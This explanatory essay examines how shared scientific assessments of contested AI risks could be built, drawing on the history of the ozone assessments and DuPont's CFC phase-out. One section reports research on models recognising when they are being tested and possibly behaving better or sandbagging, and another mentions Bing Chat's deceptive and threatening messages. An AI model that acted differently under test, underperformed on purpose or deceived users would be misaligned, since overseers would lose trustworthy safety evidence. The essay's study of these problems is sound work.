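# How industry and governments can produce and endorse shared scientific assessments of contested AI risks

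## What a shared scientific assessment is and why AI risks make it hard

A scientific assessment is a report in which experts judge what existing research shows on questions that decision-makers have asked. It involves no new research and sets no rules. Governments have commissioned assessments of nuclear radiation, the ozone layer, climate change and biodiversity. An assessment is *shared* when both the companies making a product and the governments that may regulate it accept its account of the evidence. They can still disagree about what to do, but they no longer have to argue about the facts first.

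A shared scientific assessment differs from several kinds of document that resemble it. Original research reports new findings, such as the result of an experiment on AI models, while an assessment judges what the papers on a question support together. An assessment binds nobody, unlike a regulation such as the European Union's AI Act, which binds companies. In a political declaration, such as the one from the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England, governments state what they are willing to say jointly, and they need not show evidence for each sentence. The signatories of an open letter choose their own question and press for an outcome. In 2024, for example, Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of the US Congress wrote to California's governor to argue against a state bill on AI safety.

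Keeping assessment separate from rule-making is a deliberate choice. The UN set up its committee on the effects of atomic radiation in 1955 only to evaluate exposures and risks, and left safety standards to bodies such as the International Atomic Energy Agency. *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* (Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues, 2025) credits that division with preserving the committee's authority for nearly seven decades. The drawback is that the committee depends on others to act on its findings.

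Three efforts of this general kind cover AI in 2026. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, a series that began after the Bletchley summit and has an advisory panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN AI panel) consists of 40 experts whom the UN General Assembly appointed in February 2026. The Singapore Consensus, written in 2025 and updated in 2026, is a statement of research priorities in AI safety by people from companies, governments, universities and civil society. It resembles an assessment, but its contributors agreed more on what to study than on what studies have found.

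### Credibility, relevance and legitimacy

*Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2002) examines why many careful assessments go unread by their intended readers, using cases that range from water management in the United States to El Niño forecasting in southern Africa. It concludes that information needs three qualities to influence decisions, a result also published in the journal article *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003). Information is credible if its users think it meets scientific standards. It is relevant (the paper's word is "salient") if it bears on a choice they face and reaches them in time. It is legitimate if they think the process was fair and took account of their concerns. Each audience judges all three for itself, so a company's engineers and a ministry's lawyers can read the same chapter and disagree on all of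 them.

Falling short on a single quality is enough to make an assessment fail. The Global Biodiversity Assessment of the 1990s lacked relevance for its main audience, the countries that had joined the Convention on Biological Diversity. They had little interest in the questions its authors chose and largely ignored the answers. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose member governments commission and approve assessments by scientists, had problems with legitimacy in its early years, when participants from developing countries objected that the process included too few of their scientists and perspectives.

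A 2024 AI policy article, though not an assessment, shows how undisclosed industry ties can weaken credibility. Seventeen researchers published the article, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) pointed out that five of the seventeen had industry ties that the article did not disclose. One was a vice president at Meta, and others had co-founded AI or data companies. The publishers later added a note that several authors had unlisted affiliations, without saying which. These ties have no bearing on whether the article's argument is right, but they give a reader who dislikes its conclusion a respectable reason to stop reading.

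The qualities also conflict with each other. Cash and colleagues observe that involving decision-makers makes the questions more relevant but can make the science look political, while isolating the scientists has the opposite effects. Including company scientists on an author team presumably involves a similar tradeoff, because they know things that nobody else on the team knows, but their presence somewhat reduces trust in the team.

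The three qualities explain less well why the United States, Canada and Australia rejected the final version of an international assessment of agricultural science. Over 400 experts worked on the assessment between 2005 and 2008, and their reports favoured agroecology and criticised industrial farming. Velasco and colleagues call the work rigorous and attribute the rejection to economic interests and entrenched policy positions. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether an audience found the process unfair or disliked the result, and a government or company that disliked the result has a strong incentive to say the process was unfair.

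### The four parts a company can play

A company can supply evidence to an assessment, review its drafts, help write it, or endorse it when it is done. As of 2026, there are AI examples of the first three. Anthropic, one of the "frontier developers" that build the most capable general-purpose models, publishes long "system cards" of test results with its models, and assessors cite them. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists 18 industry reviewers, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its writers took up reviewers' comments where they thought it appropriate and kept full discretion over the text. Company staff helped write the Singapore Consensus. The best-known precedent for endorsement with real consequences is from outside AI. In 1988, DuPont accepted the evidence that its chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigeration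 and sprays, were destroying ozone.

Reviewing, contributing to or supporting an assessment does not imply agreeing with it. The 2026 report carries a disclaimer that its text does not necessarily represent the views of the chair, the contributors or the governments that supported it. This protects the writers' independence, but it also means that a company that reviewed the report can dispute any finding the day after publication without contradicting itself.

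Assessors need the companies because the companies hold much of the evidence. Developers know what data they trained a model on, what safety problems arose and how the model performed on internal tests, and Bengio and colleagues note that much of this stays undisclosed. Outsiders cannot easily recreate this evidence because training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and that cost has grown about 3.5-fold each year since 2020. Outsiders also lack the companies' internal systems, which are more capable than the ones they sell.

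The distrust arises because a finding that a product is dangerous can lead to lost sales, delays or lawsuits for its maker, whereas much of any harm from the product falls on other people. A developer that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious rival. Casper and colleagues add that lawyers commonly advise companies against putting dangers in writing, since an opposing attorney may later read the document to a jury. As an example of the information outsiders miss, they cite Microsoft's Bing Chat, which sent some users deceptive and threatening messages in early 2023. Microsoft fixed the product but never published an account of what had gone wrong. No law required it to publish one, and it had little to gain by doing so.

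### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues organise their report around the "evidence dilemma". AI systems gain capabilities quickly, while evidence about the risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers who act early may entrench ineffective or harmful rules, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the UN AI panel described much the same problem in its preliminary report of July 2026, warning that policymakers need evidence to govern AI well but may have lost the chance to use it by the time it is firm.

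AI capabilities advance much faster than governments pass major legislation or older scientific assessments are completed. In early 2026, Bengio and colleagues estimated that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. Major legislation typically takes years, and Velasco and colleagues put the older assessments at five to seven years per cycle. For that reason, the UN AI panel is to report annually.

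The dilemma is more serious for some risks than for others. The evidence is already solid for some, such as harm from AI-generated media. For risks that depend on future capabilities, researchers must rely on laboratory studies, modelling and theory, and informed experts can disagree about the same evidence, including how likely the harm is, how bad it would be or how it would come about. These are the contested risks, for which a shared assessment is both most useful and hardest to write.

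### An example: tests that models can recognise

Much of the evidence about an AI model's safety comes from tests run before release. These tests are informative only if the model behaves as it would in ordinary use. Researchers call a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested "evaluation awareness". A model with this ability may behave better than usual, or deliberately do worse at a dangerous task, which would mislead everyone who relies on the results.

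There is now little doubt that AI models can distinguish tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether twelve models could tell which of 746 transcripts came from tests and which from real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 means ranking every test above every real conversation. The newest model in each commercial family did best.

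The size of the ability is less certain, because its measured size depends on the method used. Li and colleagues found that about 11% of the variation in the models' judgements of real conversations came from which AI model had written the replies, which should not matter, and that this could change how the models ranked. They also found that questions that elicited the ability well in one model could do little better than chance on another.

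Experts disagree about whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, review the studies and call the evidence mixed. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found that when openly available reasoning models state that they are in a test, the statement has little effect on their behaviour. Aranguri and Bloom found that it made one model, Kimi K2.5, refuse more requests on a safety benchmark. Schoen and colleagues found that reasoning about being tested reduced covert misbehaviour, which would mean that part of the apparent benefit of some safety training comes from models recognising the test. Researchers also cannot rely on a model's output to show whether it has recognised a test. In six open models, Heidari and colleagues detected an internal signal that separated test prompts from ordinary ones, yet at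 least 93.9% of each model's answers showed no awareness of a test, and the signal barely predicted which answers did.

Models' awareness of being tested has already stopped one safety assessment. In January 2026 Anthropic gave the testing organisation Apollo Research access to early versions of its model Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo saw no egregious misbehaviour, but the model remarked so often that it was being tested that Apollo declined to give a formal verdict. It wrote that its work should not count as evidence for or against the model's alignment (whether its behaviour matches its developer's intentions). The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested the same model for three working days. The model mentioned being evaluated in only 2.3% of interactions, against about 11% for two predecessors, but it was better at recognising tests. When asked to pick out the test from a pair of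 conversations, it was right 80% of the time, against 62% and 72% for the predecessors. The institute found no sabotage of safety research, but cautioned that the model might behave differently outside a test.

An assessor could report with some confidence that current models recognise tests and that newer ones do so better, but nobody yet knows how much this inflates safety results. A company could truthfully say that testers found no sabotage while a regulator said that the tests cannot rule it out, and both statements would survive review. Evidence and assessments can also lag behind model releases. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the same month that Bengio and colleagues published a report based on evidence from before December 2025. Li and colleagues' measurements of Opus 4.6 did not appear until September.

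### Whether asking for evidence first serves delay

When evidence comes this slowly, insisting on it before acting can amount to a decision not to act. Casper and colleagues make this their main objection to "evidence-based AI policy", and they can point to the history of tobacco. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress that it should do nothing about tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". S. J. Green, who ran research at British American Tobacco and later broke with the company, called the demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay". A company that wants time could use a shared assessment in the same way, by quoting each uncertainty in it and asking for another edition.

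The people on the other side vary, and most have no product to protect. They worry about acting too early, which is one half of the dilemma. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* argues that "highly committal" policy should require a high standard of evidence for the risks that motivate it. The Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that estimates of the probability of catastrophe from human-level AI mean little, because there are no past cases to calibrate them against.

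Casper and colleagues respond by dividing regulation into two kinds. Substantive rules, such as a ban on a food ingredient, limit what developers may do, while process rules, such as a nutrition labeling requirement, govern how they do it. They concede that thin evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, but argue that it is a reason to pass process rules, because these produce evidence. They list fifteen, including registration of frontier models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, the United States and the United Kingdom each had only one of the fifteen fully in place, a government AI institute. Bengio and colleagues report that China, the European Union and the United States have since begun to introduce similar measures, too recently for anyone to know how well they work.

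The reply seems right but incomplete. Paperwork costs developers something, but much less than a ban, and a government can drop the requirement if it later finds it demanded too much. The reply leaves open how much evidence a substantive rule needs. On that question the two camps are closer than their papers' titles suggest, since both accept that weak evidence counts against heavy intervention. An assessment cannot settle the question, because the answer depends on how one weighs a needless rule against an avoidable harm, but it can spare the two camps a second argument about what the evidence is. Kapoor, Casper and Rishi Bommasani, the lead author of the evidence-first article, all belong to the writing group of the 2026 International AI Safety Report.

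## How the ozone assessments were made and why CFC makers came to accept them

In March 1988 an international panel of scientists reported that the ozone layer was thinning over the northern hemisphere. Nine days later DuPont, the world's largest maker of CFCs, announced that it would stop producing them. Few companies have accepted a scientific assessment at such apparent cost. The announcement came fourteen years after chemists first warned that CFCs could damage the ozone layer, and people who have studied the case disagree about how much the science influenced DuPont's decision.

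### The hypothesis and DuPont's promise

CFCs are non-toxic and react with almost nothing, which made them useful in refrigerators and spray cans. In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock, who had invented an instrument that could detect traces of them, found that nearly all the CFCs ever released were still in the air. In a 1974 paper in *Nature*, Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California at Irvine, proposed that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine. The chlorine converts ozone into ordinary oxygen and emerges unchanged, so it can repeat the process. Resources' *Aerosol sprays timing the phaseout* estimates that it does so about 10,000 times. With less ozone overhead, more ultraviolet light reaches the ground and causes more skin cancer.

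Nobody had yet observed a loss of ozone. The hypothesis rested on laboratory chemistry and computer models, and Physics Today reported in October 1975 that different groups' results agreed to within a factor of about two. Some calculations put the eventual loss at 7% or more if emissions continued at the 1972 rate.

DuPont owned more than half of US CFC production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. In 1974 its vice president Raymond McCarthy told Congress that the idea that CFCs deplete ozone was "purely speculative", according to Multinational Monitor (1990). The company wrote in a *New York Times* advertisement on 30 June 1975 that if "reputable evidence" showed that some fluorocarbons endangered health by depleting ozone, "we are prepared to stop production of the offending compounds". This quotation appears in *Du Pont*, a campaign text hostile to the company, but DuPont's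 chairman confirmed the commitment in 1988.

DuPont did not say who would judge whether evidence was reputable, or how much damage would count. Until the company and its critics both accepted one body's judgement, DuPont could decide for itself that the condition had not been met.

Consumers acted before such a body existed. In 1975 Johnson Wax, a large consumer products company, announced that it would take CFCs out of its sprays. Other companies followed, and in 1978 the US government ended most aerosol uses. European governments rejected the American approach. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) estimates that DuPont and other US makers lost about 20% of the global market. DuPont's managers concluded that regulators had acted on public fears that activists had distorted, and they remembered the market share they had lost by being regulated alone.

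### What the manufacturers contributed to the science

CFC manufacturers began paying for research before anyone had accused them of causing harm. In July 1972 DuPont invited CFC makers worldwide to a seminar, arguing that nearly a billion pounds of the gases were escaping each year and that it was prudent to find out what they did. Fifteen companies attended and set up a joint programme under the Chemical Manufacturers Association, a US trade body. After 1974 the programme's governing committee, the Fluorocarbon Program Panel, turned most of its attention to ozone. Each company had one vote on the panel, which paid university and other outside scientists to do the research. *Effect of Chlorofluorocarbons on the Atmosphere* (Block, Magid and Ward, 1985) records that by June 1985 the panel had reviewed about 580 proposals and funded projects worth $16.9 million. Almost a third of the money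 went on measurements in the atmosphere. The funding was significant for a small research field but tiny compared with CFC sales, which by 1988 were worth $600 million a year to DuPont alone.

The panel helped pay for a monitoring network. Molina and Rowland had not known whether CFCs would stay in the air for years, decades or centuries. In 1978 Ronald Prinn of MIT and colleagues in several countries started the Atmospheric Lifetime Experiment to find out, with stations at clean-air sites such as the west coast of Ireland. The University of Bristol's *35 years monitoring the changing composition of our atmosphere* (2013) explains the method. If the atmosphere holds an amount B of a gas, the world emits E of it each year, and the amount in the air grows by G each year, then the atmosphere destroys E − G a year, and the average lifetime of the gas is B / (E − G).

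The stations could measure B and G, but only the producers could supply the figures behind E. The trade association had an accounting firm, Alexander Grant & Company, collect each company's production and sales figures and compile the totals, which appeared in reports such as the Chemical Manufacturers Association's *1981 World Production and Sales of Fluorocarbons FC-11 and FC-12*. Using an outside accountant presumably let rivals contribute without showing each other their figures. The totals were incomplete because the association never obtained reliable figures from the Soviet Union, Eastern Europe or China.

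The first five years of measurements gave lifetimes of 75 years for CFC-11 and 110 years for CFC-12, the two most widely used compounds. These results went against the sponsors' interests, since they meant that gas already in the air would go on destroying ozone for generations, but the manufacturers kept paying for the work. The Chemical Manufacturers Association's *Recent Research Results and Future Directions* (1986) lists their panel as a co-funder of the network's next phase, with two US government agencies and Australia's national science agency. The network, now called the Advanced Global Atmospheric Gases Experiment (AGAGE), later helped to monitor compliance with the ban. According to MIT's *Probing atmosphere protecting biosphere*, its data helped scientists trace a surge in CFC-11 emissions after 2013 to eastern China, and then confirm that most of the surge had stopped.

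The last contribution came after governments had agreed to cut CFCs. Within months of the 1987 treaty, fifteen large producers formed the Alternative Fluorocarbons Environmental Acceptability Study (AFEAS) to study how the replacement chemicals would affect ozone and climate, while a sister programme tested their toxicity. The producers wanted to avoid replacing one harmful gas with another, and sharing the work spared each company from repeating it. AFEAS's *Scientific Assessment of Stratospheric Ozone* (1989) reported the results and became the second volume of that year's official international assessment.

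The researchers do not seem to have shaped their findings to please their sponsors. In early 1986 the Chemical Manufacturers Association reported no significant trend in total ozone, but a statistically significant decline of about 0.3% a year between 38 and 43 kilometres up, where models predicted that chlorine would destroy the largest percentage of ozone.

The programme missed the importance of chemical reactions on solid surfaces. In a project funded in 1984, R. Atkinson of the University of California at Riverside set out to measure how chlorine nitrate reacts with water vapour and hydrogen chloride. Solid surfaces seemed to speed up both reactions, so Atkinson planned to use large chambers to keep the walls from interfering. Two years later the association reported that the reactions were too slow to matter when all the chemicals were gases. By May 1988, scientists believed that surface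 reactions of this kind were the key to the very fast ozone loss over Antarctica (C&EN 1988). Atkinson's design was sensible for studying a gas reaction, and nobody else had predicted the Antarctic loss either.

The sponsors' interests are easier to see in what they asked for while the research went on. In the 1970s DuPont told Congress and regulators that they could safely wait two or three years for results. In 1985 the industry still officially held that a consensus must rest on measurements, "not theory alone", and that there was time to make them without significant risk. The research it funded produced good data but also gave it an argument for delay, much like the one Casper and colleagues found in the history of tobacco.

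### From competing national reports to one international assessment

By 1985 there were too many ozone assessments. Block and colleagues list recent ones from the US National Academy of Sciences, NASA, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), a British royal commission and a committee of the UN Environment Programme (UNEP). Industry had a seat on the UNEP committee. The manufacturers' association attended its November 1979 meeting in Paris alongside eleven governments, according to UNEP's meeting report.

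Estimates of ozone loss also kept changing. A National Academy report that predicted an eventual loss of 16% led the EPA in 1980 to propose limits on CFC uses other than aerosols. In March 1982 the academy lowered its forecast to between 5 and 9%, according to a chronology from NJIT, the New Jersey Institute of Technology. Soon afterwards the forecast fell to between 2 and 4%. Pielke, in *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg*, writes that the science became more uncertain in these years as researchers discovered how complicated the atmosphere was, and that opponents of regulation in Congress seized on the 1982 report. DuPont stopped funding its research on substitutes. Customers would not pay more for a replacement while CFCs stayed legal, and the case for banning them seemed to be weakening.

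The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), NASA, UNEP, the European Commission and a West German research body, among others, responded to this confusion by sponsoring a joint assessment. WMO's *Atmospheric Ozone 1985* (1985) was a three-volume account of what controls the ozone layer, and Molina sat on its panel. WMO had published an earlier report in 1981, but the 1985 one became the common reference. Until then, anyone could quote whichever of five reports suited them, but now both sides at least started their calculations from the same assessment.

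Two industry analyses reached conclusions that sounded very different but were compatible, because the size of the ozone loss depends mostly on how fast CFC production grows and how far ahead one looks. The Chemical Manufacturers Association took a scenario from the 1985 assessment in which CFC emissions grew by 1.5% a year until 2000 and then levelled off, and calculated that total ozone would be only 0.4% lower in 2000 than in 1985. In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joseph Steed and Mack McFarland, used models and assumptions similar to the assessment's and found that growth in production would cause significant ozone loss in almost every scenario they tried. The growth rate came from the industry's own production figures. Refrigeration, car air conditioning and foams had more than made up for the lost aerosol sales, and DuPont expected growth of several per cent a year to continue indefinitely.

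In September 1986 DuPont changed its policy and called for an international limit on CFC emissions. In a statement under the name of Joseph Glas, head of its Freon division, the company repeated that current emissions posed no immediate danger but accepted that emissions of three to five times the current level would cause significant depletion. DuPont had argued for a decade that governments should wait because the science was unsettled. It now argued that since scientists could not specify a safe rate of growth, and might need decades to do so, it would be "prudent to limit" emissions in the meantime.

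DuPont was responding to more than the assessment. In 1985 British scientists had reported a deep seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, which the press called a hole. Its cause was still in dispute in 1986, but it had put CFCs back on the front pages, and the EPA was saying publicly that only an immediate 85% cut in production would stop chlorine from accumulating. Steed believed that strict US rules were inevitable unless the industry acted first. In September 1987, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required cuts of about half over the following decade or so. DuPont supported the treaty but still said that the science did not justify an immediate reduction.

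### The Ozone Trends Panel

The next assessment was meant to settle how fast ozone was declining, because satellite and ground measurements disagreed. In 1985 analysts of satellite data reported that ozone had been falling by about 1% a year worldwide since 1979, a startling rate. Ground stations also pointed to a decline, but a smaller one. In October 1986 NASA, two other US agencies, WMO and UNEP formed the Ozone Trends Panel to investigate. Robert Watson of NASA chaired the panel, and more than 100 scientists took part.

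The Ozone Trends Panel went beyond the review of published papers that most assessors do. It reanalysed nearly all the ground and satellite measurements itself and applied one method of error analysis to all of them. Watson explains in the panel's *Introduction* that the satellite instruments relied on a diffuser plate, which degraded in orbit at a rate that nobody could determine exactly. Earlier analysts had made incorrect assumptions about that rate, so their trends were "erroneously large". The panel corrected the satellite record by comparing it with measurements taken from the ground of the same patch of sky at nearly the same time.

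It then checked the ground record and removed the effects of natural cycles such as changes in the sun's output. Ozone had still fallen by 1.7 to 3.0% between 1969 and 1986 at latitudes from 30 to 64 degrees north, a band that includes most of the United States and Europe. The winter loss was 2.3 to 6.2%, whereas models had predicted 0.8 to 2.0% for roughly the same band. The industry-funded statisticians had missed this loss two years earlier, at least partly because they were looking for a change in the year-round global average.

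The panel concluded that the weight of evidence "strongly indicates" that man-made chlorine was mainly responsible for the ozone loss over Antarctica. It was less certain about the northern losses, saying only that they "may be due wholly, or in part" to trace gases, mainly CFCs. A company that wanted to wait could have cited that uncertainty as a reason.

DuPont's McFarland was the only industry member of the Ozone Trends Panel. According to the panel's contributor list, he was in the group that wrote the chapter on total ozone, the source of the northern figures. Rowland, whose hypothesis DuPont had once called speculative, chaired that group. It probably also helped that the panel had just rejected the most alarming numbers in circulation. A company scientist who had seen the satellite trends fail the test had good reason to believe the ground trends that passed it.

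### Three weeks in March 1988

On 22 February 1988 three US senators, Max Baucus, Dave Durenberger and Robert Stafford, wrote to DuPont and challenged it to keep its 1970s promise. Richard Heckert, DuPont's chairman, repeated the promise in his reply on 4 March but wrote that "scientific evidence does not point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions". He added that there was no measure of how much CFCs had contributed to any observed change in ozone.

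By then the panel had almost finished its analysis. Its members had met peer reviewers in late January, and McFarland must have known roughly what the panel would conclude. It is unclear whether Heckert knew. Maxwell and Briscoe write that McFarland and Steed made their recommendation to the head of the Freon division only after the study was public.

The panel released its executive summary on 15 March. McFarland and Steed advised that production would have to fall almost to zero for the stratosphere to recover, and senior management agreed in less than a week. On 24 March, twenty days after his refusal, Heckert wrote to the senators again. He called the panel's report "important new information" and said DuPont would make "an orderly transition to the total phase-out" of the compounds, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killer*. He gave no date. Officials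 said they hoped to have substitutes for refrigeration within five years.

DuPont also went further than the panel had. Its own published analysis showed that the rate of ozone destruction would more than double over the next century even if countries carried out the Montreal cuts in half the time (Los Angeles Times, *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*). DuPont had told senators at the start of the month that dramatic cuts were unnecessary, but it was now telling them that the treaty was too weak.

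### Why DuPont gave way

DuPont has always credited the science for its decision. Heckert later said that the company acted as soon as hard evidence appeared, and another executive, Dwight Bedsole, told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects that week. In testimony years later, DuPont attributed the decision to the consensus in the panel's report "and our evaluation of that science". The dates support this account, because the panel published its findings between 4 and 24 March, while the company's substitutes came no closer to market and the terms of the treaty stayed the same.

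Maxwell and Briscoe think instead that DuPont made its real choice in 1986, for commercial reasons, and that the events of March 1988 only sped it up. CFC-11 and CFC-12 had become poor businesses, with too much manufacturing capacity and prices that had not risen in real terms for over a decade. DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, and fewer than six companies had the skill and capital to make them on a large scale. Buyers would accept the higher price because coolant is a small part of the cost of a refrigerator. But nobody would buy the substitutes while the cheaper CFCs were legal, so DuPont needed governments to create the market. Pielke adds that in 1980 DuPont had patented a process for making HFC-134a, the leading substitute, and quotes the head of its Freon division in 1988 on the prospect of a "billion-pound market".

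DuPont's CFC patents had expired in the 1940s, as Smith (1998) notes in *Ethics of Du Pont's CFC Strategy 1975–1995*. The common claim that the company turned against CFCs because its patents were running out is therefore wrong.

The profit motive explains why DuPont was willing to give up CFCs, but not why it refused on 4 March. The profits weren't secure either, because Congress taxed the windfall from rising CFC prices, and electronics manufacturers, who bought the most profitable of the remaining CFCs, switched to washing circuit boards with water-based solutions or stopped washing them altogether.

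The treaty also removed US makers' worry that they would face limits their foreign rivals did not. In the 1970s they had lost aerosol sales at home while European producers went on selling CFCs for sprays, and in 1986 they again faced the prospect of one-sided limits. The environmental group NRDC had sued the EPA for failing to act on its own 1980 finding that CFCs were dangerous, and won a settlement that committed the agency to a decision on domestic production. NRDC's *Clean Air Warrior* argues that this gave the Reagan administration a reason to want a treaty, since otherwise only American companies would face limits. DuPont supported the Montreal Protocol on condition that European producers gained no advantage from it. Governments had signed the treaty by March 1988, and although it would not take effect until the following January, every large producer had to plan for a much smaller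 market.

The Montreal Protocol required only a 50% cut in CFCs, but DuPont offered to phase them out completely. The Protocol had already been agreed by 4 March, when Heckert still saw no reason to go beyond it.

The European manufacturers Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), Hoechst and Atochem also belonged to the Fluorocarbon Program Panel, paid for the same research as DuPont and could read the same 1985 assessment. Yet in 1987 they would accept only limits that left room for some growth, and they suspected that DuPont had made a breakthrough in substitutes. Companies with the same evidence took different positions, which suggests that the evidence was not enough to settle policy.

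On balance, substitutes and the treaty seem to explain why DuPont could afford to stop making CFCs, while the panel's report explains why it decided to do so in March 1988 and why it chose a complete phase-out. The science had been available in some form since 1974 without leading DuPont to that decision, and when estimates of ozone loss fell in the early 1980s, the company shelved its substitutes. DuPont's belief in the findings is also hard to separate from its expectation that regulators would believe them. Company officials knew that the report would bring faster rules, and DuPont's head of external affairs, Malloy, wanted the company to announce first and take most of the credit. In September 1988 the head of the EPA cited the panel when calling for cuts beyond those in the treaty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988). So even if DuPont had cared only about money,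 it would have had to respond to an assessment that governments trusted.

### After the announcement

DuPont kept arguing with regulators after it accepted the science. In January 1990 it testified that ending CFC production by July 1996 would cause "severe economic and social disruption", according to the Cry Wolf Project's collection of industry warnings. That June, governments agreed to phase out CFCs completely by 2000. In October 1991, after a new UNEP and WMO assessment found that ozone was disappearing faster than expected, DuPont moved its own deadline for CFCs to 1996, the year it had warned against (Los Angeles Times, *Du Pont Will Accelerate CFC Phase-Out*, 1991).

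The assessments have continued about every four years, with companion reports on environmental effects and on technology. The scientists who write them follow a fixed timetable. For the 2026 edition, NOAA, the US atmospheric agency, scheduled two rounds of drafts, a 1 June deadline for journals to accept all cited papers, and a week-long panel review in Geneva in July. The executive summary was due in September and the full report is due on 31 December 2026. The latest full edition is from 2022. It projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*.

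### Which of these conditions hold for AI

The CFC industry most closely resembles frontier AI in its small number of companies. The Fluorocarbon Program Panel had nineteen member manufacturers in 1986, and they accounted for almost all production in the Americas, Western Europe, Japan and Australia. There are also few frontier AI developers, so an assessment needs the cooperation of only a handful of firms. The resemblance is weaker than it looks, because some developers publish models that anyone can download and modify, whereas CFC plants stayed where their owners had built them.

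AI risk is much harder to measure than ozone loss. Scientists could measure the thickness of the ozone layer in the same way at dozens of stations, with records going back to the 1950s, and ground instruments provided an independent check when satellite data were misleading. Even so, they did not agree that the layer was thinning until 1988. "AI risk" covers many possible harms with no common unit, and none has a long record. An AI model may also behave differently because it detects that it is being tested, whereas a satellite's diffuser plate degrades in the same way whether or not anyone is studying it.

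AI developers have nothing comparable to HFC-134a. Limits on CFCs made DuPont's planned substitute more valuable, but limits on the most capable AI models would mostly leave developers with less to sell. Some would lose less than others, and a company ahead in safety testing might even welcome rules that its rivals found harder to meet. Maxwell and Briscoe advise regulators to look for such divisions within an industry. They also doubt that the ozone case would carry over to climate change, where the costs of action fall heavily on a few industries, and the same doubt seems reasonable for AI.

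There is also no treaty requiring all frontier developers to cut back together. A developer that accepted a damaging finding and acted on it would do so while its competitors carried on, the position American CFC makers were in after 1978.

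## Commissioning an assessment and setting its question

The Ozone Trends Panel had an unusually good commission. Five sponsors, two of them UN bodies, asked how fast ozone was declining, a question that careful work on existing measurements could answer. Anyone who commissions an assessment of AI must also decide, with less information, who asks for the report, who pays, which office (the secretariat) organises the work, what question the experts must answer, and how often.

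### Who asks, who pays and who runs the office

At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, the UK commissioned Bengio to lead the International AI Safety Report on the state of the science. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union supported the decision. According to *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024), the UK set the procedures by itself, gave Bengio, as chair, full editorial control and limited the first mandate to a year. The UK's AI institute supplied a secretariat with technical knowledge that Pouget and colleagues doubted the UN could match.

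Bengio's team worked quickly, publishing an interim version in May 2024 and the first full report in January 2025, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* notice. But only a few dozen countries took part, most of them rich, and the question covered only the risks of general-purpose AI. Ireland's representative recorded a short dissent objecting that the tone was too negative, which is a hard objection to avoid when a report covers only risks.

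The UN AI panel has a much broader base. The General Assembly created it by consensus in August 2025, in Resolution 79/325, to fulfill a commitment UN members had made the year before in the Global Digital Compact. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ* sets out the mandate: an annual report on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, short "thematic briefs" whenever the panel thinks them necessary, and updates to the General Assembly up to twice a year. The panel may inform policy but not prescribe it, and the UN does not review or approve its findings. The resolution excludes military AI, so the panel does not cover autonomous weapons.

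WMO and UNEP set up the IPCC in 1988, and its members are 195 governments. They meet in a plenary that decides what the reports will cover and under what rules. Governments also review the drafts and approve the summary for policymakers line by line. At the other extreme, the Singapore Consensus came out of a conference that Singapore's government convened in 2025. A single host can move fast because nobody has to negotiate a mandate, but then no group of governments has asked for the assessment or promised to consider it.

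In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, suggested that the United States create an organisation to test the most powerful AI systems before release. It would be modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers regulate themselves. On 15 September OpenAI said it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, as reported in The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). As of mid-September it was still an idea, with no consensus on how to proceed. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, had already accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety.

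| Body | Who asked for it | Who pays | Calendar | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | UK government, at the 2023 summit | UK government backs the secretariat | Roughly yearly since January 2025 | Risks of general-purpose AI |
| UN AI panel | UN General Assembly | Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund | Yearly report, with briefs at any time | Opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI |
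| Singapore Consensus | Singapore's government | Singapore's government hosted the conference | 2025, updated 2026 | Priorities for AI safety research |
| IPCC | Its member governments | Governments, through voluntary contributions | Every five to seven years | Climate science, impacts and responses |
| Proposed standards body | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | Mostly industry, in Hassabis's proposal | Before each major release | Tests of the most powerful models |

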